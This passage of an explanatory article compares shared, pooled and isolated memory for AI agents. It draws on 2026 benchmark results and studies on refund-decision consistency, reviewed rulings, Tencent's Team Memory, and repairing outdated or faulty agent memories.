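|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, Qwen 3.6 | 36.90 | – | 43.06 | – | 47.16 |
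| Mind2Web, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 36.77 | – | 44.17 | – | 47.96 |
| Mind2Web, Gemma 4 | 32.22 | – | 40.67 | – | 43.13 |
| Mind2Web, Gemini 3 Flash | 38.12 | – | 45.29 | – | 47.64 |
| VitaBench, Qwen 3.6 | 6.96 | 26.93 | 26.93 | 25.90 | 29.10 |
| VitaBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.05 | 22.78 | 22.57 | 23.99 | 25.03 |
| VitaBench, Gemma 4 | 5.53 | 17.51 | 18.33 | 18.24 | 19.67 |
| VitaBench, Gemini 3 Flash | 8.69 | 20.88 | 21.88 | 22.96 | 23.13 |
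| MemoryCode, Qwen 3.6 | 2.58 | 59.84 | 66.41 | 67.38 | 69.32 |
| MemoryCode, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.39 | 77.46 | 78.37 | 77.21 | 78.53 |
| MemoryCode, Gemma 4 | 2.14 | 56.91 | 56.24 | 50.05 | 57.63 |
| MemoryCode, Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49 | 64.12 | 68.07 | 62.98 | 69.01 |

On Mind2Web, Qwen completed about 10 more steps per hundred with ShareMem than with no memory. With private memory it completed about six more, even though that memory came entirely from other websites. Separating users from one another therefore meant about four fewer completed steps per hundred than pooling their memory.

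The balance was very different on VitaBench. ShareMem raised Qwen's success rate by 22.1 percentage points over no memory, and the user's own preferences alone accounted for 20.0 of those points. Adding the user's own procedures made no difference, and adding other people's procedures contributed the last 2.2 points. An organisation that kept users' memories separate would have lost little on these tasks, but one that also withheld each user's own preferences would have lost about three-quarters of its successes.

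Pooling everything scored lower than ShareMem for every model on both benchmarks where it was tested. Results were mixed against private memory, which gives the agent only the user's own preferences. On VitaBench, full pooling raised DeepSeek's and Gemini's scores by a little over a point but lowered Qwen's by a point. On MemoryCode, it lowered Gemma's score by six points and Gemini's by five. These results come from a fairly careful form of pooling that labeled other people's preferences and reserved most retrieval slots for the user's own. When the researchers removed the reservation, fewer than two of the ten retrieved preferences belonged to the current user on average, and scores fell further.

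The benefit of sharing also depends on how much relevant experience a user already has. Hu and colleagues redistributed the Mind2Web training tasks so that users had private experience with the website in none, about half or nearly all of the tests. As that share rose, ShareMem's advantage over private memory fell from 4.1 points to 1.3 and then to −0.1. By this measure, a new employee loses more from isolation than a colleague who has done the same job many times.

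A shared pool can be small. On MemoryCode, the three ShareMem pools for Qwen ended with 40, 17 and 1 entries. When the software could add entries but not revise or delete them, the pools grew to between 462 and 493 entries, and the scores were lower in all three tests.

### What these benchmarks can't price

All three benchmarks favor agents with memory. MemoryCode's rules appear only in earlier sessions, so an agent without memory has almost no chance of following them, and its score of 1 to 3 out of 100 is weak evidence of how it would do on other coding work. The results don't show how much isolation lowers performance when the request already contains everything the agent needs. If the task is to compare three freezer bids against written requirements, isolation might not lower performance at all. Isolation could even help, as it did on the factual questions in MemSyco-Bench, where every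 memory system made the answers less accurate.

In an extra test that comes closer to a clean lane with chosen inputs, Hu and colleagues gave Qwen a user's complete list of coding rules at the start, with no shared procedures and no further searching. Qwen scored about three points higher than it did with ShareMem. Much of the apparent disadvantage of isolation on MemoryCode therefore comes from missing rules, and a person can avoid that part by writing the rules into the request. This is practical for a dozen naming conventions but much harder for years of dealings with a supplier.

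Some jobs are harder to make self-contained because each step depends on the last. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemoryArena, a benchmark of 701 such jobs with an average of seven sub-tasks each. For example, an agent might buy a camera in one session and a compatible lens in the next.

In one case, an agent had bought a television and a compact soundbar and now needed a wall mount. Under the shop's rules, compact soundbars go with articulating mounts, not low-profile ones. An agent with the full history chose an articulating mount. Another agent searched its memory by keyword, found the compatibility rules but not the record of which soundbar it had bought, and chose a low-profile mount. An agent in a clean lane would make the same mistake unless someone included the soundbar's details in the request.

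Having the history did not guarantee success, however. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed whole jobs with the full history in its prompt, and the range across four systems that stored the history outside the prompt and retrieved parts of it.

| Type of job | Full history | Four retrieval systems |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 13% | 0–4% |
| Group travel | 0% | 0% |
| Web research | 6% | 21–35% |
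| Mathematics | 37% | 16–37% |
| Physics | 40% | 15–63% |

Retrieval helped most in web research, where a single sub-task can produce more than 120,000 tokens and the full history becomes unwieldy. It did worse in shopping, where one lost detail can ruin the purchase.

MemoryArena also gave agents with the full history the correct result of every earlier sub-task, plus a short account of how to reach it. Success rose by 16 points in mathematics, by 5 in travel and web research, and by less than 2 in shopping. Even a perfect handoff form would have left most of these jobs unfinished. Newer models would probably do better than those tested. The main comparison also has no agent without memory, so it can't measure how much isolation reduces success. It does show that restoring an agent's memory may give it only part of what it needs.

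### Getting it right every time

Success rates like those for VitaBench are averages over three attempts at each task. A model could reach 33% by solving a third of the tasks every time or by solving every task once in three tries. The difference matters for consequential work, so Hu and colleagues also report the percentage of tasks that an agent solved on all three attempts.

| VitaBench, correct on all three attempts | No memory | Preferences only | Private memory | Everything pooled | ShareMem |
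|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 | 1.69% | 9.99% | 9.34% | 8.43% | 11.28% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.33% | 7.65% | 7.65% | 7.52% | 9.08% |
| Gemma 4 | 1.82% | 3.89% | 3.37% | 4.41% | 4.02% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.24% | 4.41% | 5.06% | 5.84% | 4.93% |

ShareMem did best with Qwen and DeepSeek, while full pooling did best with Gemma and Gemini. Many of the gaps are tiny. For example, Gemini's 5.06% with private memory and 4.93% with ShareMem differ by one task (39 versus 38 out of 771). The results give no good reason to choose one form of sharing over another for repeatability, although every form of memory beat having none.

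The absolute numbers are more worrying than the ranking. With ShareMem, Qwen solved half of the tasks at least once but only 11% of all tasks every time, so it was consistent on fewer than one in four of the tasks it solved at least once. For Gemini, that proportion was 21% without memory and 11% with ShareMem. It probably fell because memory let Gemini solve harder tasks, but only some of the time.

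This measure doesn't capture every kind of consistency, since an agent that gives the same wrong answer three times scores zero. ShareMem also started each of its three runs through the benchmark with no procedures and built a new collection from the tasks it completed, so the agent's memory could differ between attempts at the same task. An organisation that froze one version of its memory might see less variation than these figures suggest.

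### Two guests with the same boiler

Consistency also means treating similar cases alike. A model working in a clean lane can't check how a similar case was decided in another lane, so its answer may differ even when both lanes use the same model and written policy.

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which a guest in a holiday flat asks for a refund because the hot water runs out after about ten minutes of showering and takes an hour to come back. The policy, paraphrased from Airbnb's, covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided the request six times without seeing any other case, approving it three times and refusing it three times.

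Now suppose that two guests stay in neighbouring flats with the same type of boiler and make the same complaint. The company handles each request in a clean lane. If p is the probability that a lane approves, the probability that the two guests get different answers is:

P(different) = 2p(1 − p)

The two lanes would reach different decisions 50% of the time if the model approves half the time, and 37.5% of the time if it approves only a quarter of the time. Each decision would look reasonable to an auditor who read its log, since each lane applied the policy to the correct facts, so the auditor would have to compare the two decisions to see the unfairness.

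Such close calls may not be common. Yao and colleagues wrote 310 requests under nine policies and kept 65 that the model had both approved and denied in four attempts. In 34 further attempts, the model approved only 24 of the 65 between 25% and 75% of the time. A real refund office might see more close calls or fewer. Rereading the policy would not easily eliminate them, though. Human annotators judged 40 of the requests and found that the policy did not directly settle 35 of them.

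Letting each lane see how the company decided similar cases made the model consistent in the hot-water case, but its decision depended on what the records contained. The model saw three weaker complaints from the same stay, including one about a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side. It refused the new request in all six runs when those complaints were recorded as refusals, and approved it in all six when they were recorded as approvals, which the policy didn't support.

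Across all nine policies, changing the recorded outcomes from refusal to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 points. When a keyword search picked the past cases from a store, reversing the stored outcomes still moved decisions by 25 points. A warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced the 39-point effect to 22 points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded outcomes. The researchers detected no such effect in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

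Past cases can still distort new decisions when their outcomes are deleted and only the facts remain. Compared with a guest who had no hot water for an entire winter stay, a guest who got only ten minutes of hot water seems to have had a minor inconvenience, and DeepSeek refused the new request every time. All six Claude and GPT models approved less often after seeing stronger cases without outcomes than after seeing weaker ones, by 13 to 41 points. A company that pools raw case files could therefore end up with decisions that depend on which files the search happens to find.

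### A reference that every run can read and none can change

A reviewed reference is a compromise between isolated lanes and a pool of old cases. A manager decides the hot-water question once and writes a ruling, such as "hot water that runs out within ten minutes is a failed amenity, even if it returns within an hour". The ruling includes a version number, the date, the manager's name and the reason. Every lane receives it with the policy, and no lane can edit it. The two guests now get the same answer, and each log records which version the lane used.

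It is still unclear whether a ruling works better than examples. A ruling gives the model no other guest's story to compare with the new one, so it should avoid the contrast effect, but Yao and colleagues didn't test this. They cite work by Chen and Zhang in which past decisions guided models better than general rules in most of the communities studied. A company could try both on its own close calls before choosing.

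The ruling can be wrong, and then every lane that follows it repeats the error. Suppose 400 guests have this problem over a year and all of them deserve a refund. Isolated lanes that approve half the time would wrongly refuse about 200. If the manager had ruled against refunds and the lanes followed that ruling, they would refuse all 400. The error would also be harder to notice, because neighbours who get the same answer have less reason to complain than neighbours who get different ones.

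However, a faulty shared ruling would be easier to fix. The logs would list every decision made under the faulty version, so the company could reopen all 400. With isolated lanes, someone would have to reread every case to find the 200 mistakes. A sensible precaution is to have a person decide a sample of requests each month without seeing the ruling, since a growing number of disagreements would suggest that the ruling should be reviewed.

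Mind2Web tests by Hu and colleagues suggest that entries are worth reviewing before they are shared. When the team replaced human demonstrations with agents' own attempts, including failed ones, Qwen's result fell from 46.6% to 40.7% with ShareMem, but by only 1.5 points with private memory. ShareMem's procedures usually came from the website in the test, so their mistakes were more relevant to the task.

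A very strict review can leave a company with little to share. In a test that started with empty memory, the researchers admitted only attempts in which the agent got a minimum percentage of steps right. Raising the minimum from 50% to 90% improved ShareMem's result slightly, from 37.9% to 39.0%. At 99.9%, the result fell to 37.8% because only 34 attempts qualified, compared with 192 at 50%.

### Tencent's Team Memory and the problem of wrong entries

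Tencent, the Chinese technology company, released a beta of Team Memory, a shared memory for agents, in August 2026. It stores conversation history, skills (procedures from completed work), wiki pages made from documents, and a map of the team's code. Each agent receives what its role requires. According to Tencent Cloud's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026), an agent that fixes bugs would get the code map and past troubleshooting, while one that analyses requirements would get the project wiki and earlier discussions.

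The product has several features of a reviewed reference. New items start private, and an owner can share them with the whole team, chosen people or roles, or a single agent. Skills go through review and get a version number before the team can use them. The system also records each item's owner, status and usage history. But the shared pool can include conversation history as well as reviewed procedures, so it is broader than ShareMem's. One colleague's "prefers Northgate" could reach the whole team if someone shared the conversation that contained it.

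Kerner (2026) points out in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* that Tencent's documentation doesn't explain how to correct or retire a fact that other agents have already used, or what happens when two agents' memories conflict. Developers raised the same questions within hours of the launch. One asked whose version takes precedence when two colleagues' agents have recorded contradictory facts about the same code.

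Keeping outdated facts in memory can be worse than having no memory. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites an experiment in which the facts changed partway through. An agent that only ever added to its memory then scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

Replacing the wrong entry may not be enough either, because agents may have stored conclusions drawn from it. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated supply-chain assistant that received 24 facts, six of them false, answered questions from them, and stored each answer in memory. After the false facts were corrected, the assistant answered 90.7% of related questions correctly when an outdated conclusion remained in memory. Removing the conclusion raised this to 99.6%.

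To find such conclusions, the system needs a record of what each one was based on, but it doesn't need to recheck them all. For example, a supplier could qualify by having either a safety certificate or a recent inspection. If it turns out to have no certificate, it still qualifies as long as the inspection took place. Only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were wrong after the correction.

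Chae and colleagues had a model note only the facts that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, these notes covered about half of the true connections but were enough to find at least 95% of the conclusions that needed repair. With random notes of the same size, the figure was about two-thirds. The method worked with yes-or-no facts and fixed rules, but a team's real conversations would be messier.

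Cruder repairs throw away useful material. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a customer-support agent whose summary had drifted from the facts. Deleting the memories the agent had retrieved left its answer incomplete, and a full reset erased the support history it needed. A selective repair kept four later memories that had come partly from the faulty summary, because other evidence also supported them.

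The hot-water ruling would be simpler to repair because the lanes that read it can't write their conclusions to shared memory. The manager would have to correct the ruling and reopen the decisions that relied on it, but wouldn't have to search the company's memory for everything that agents had inferred from it.
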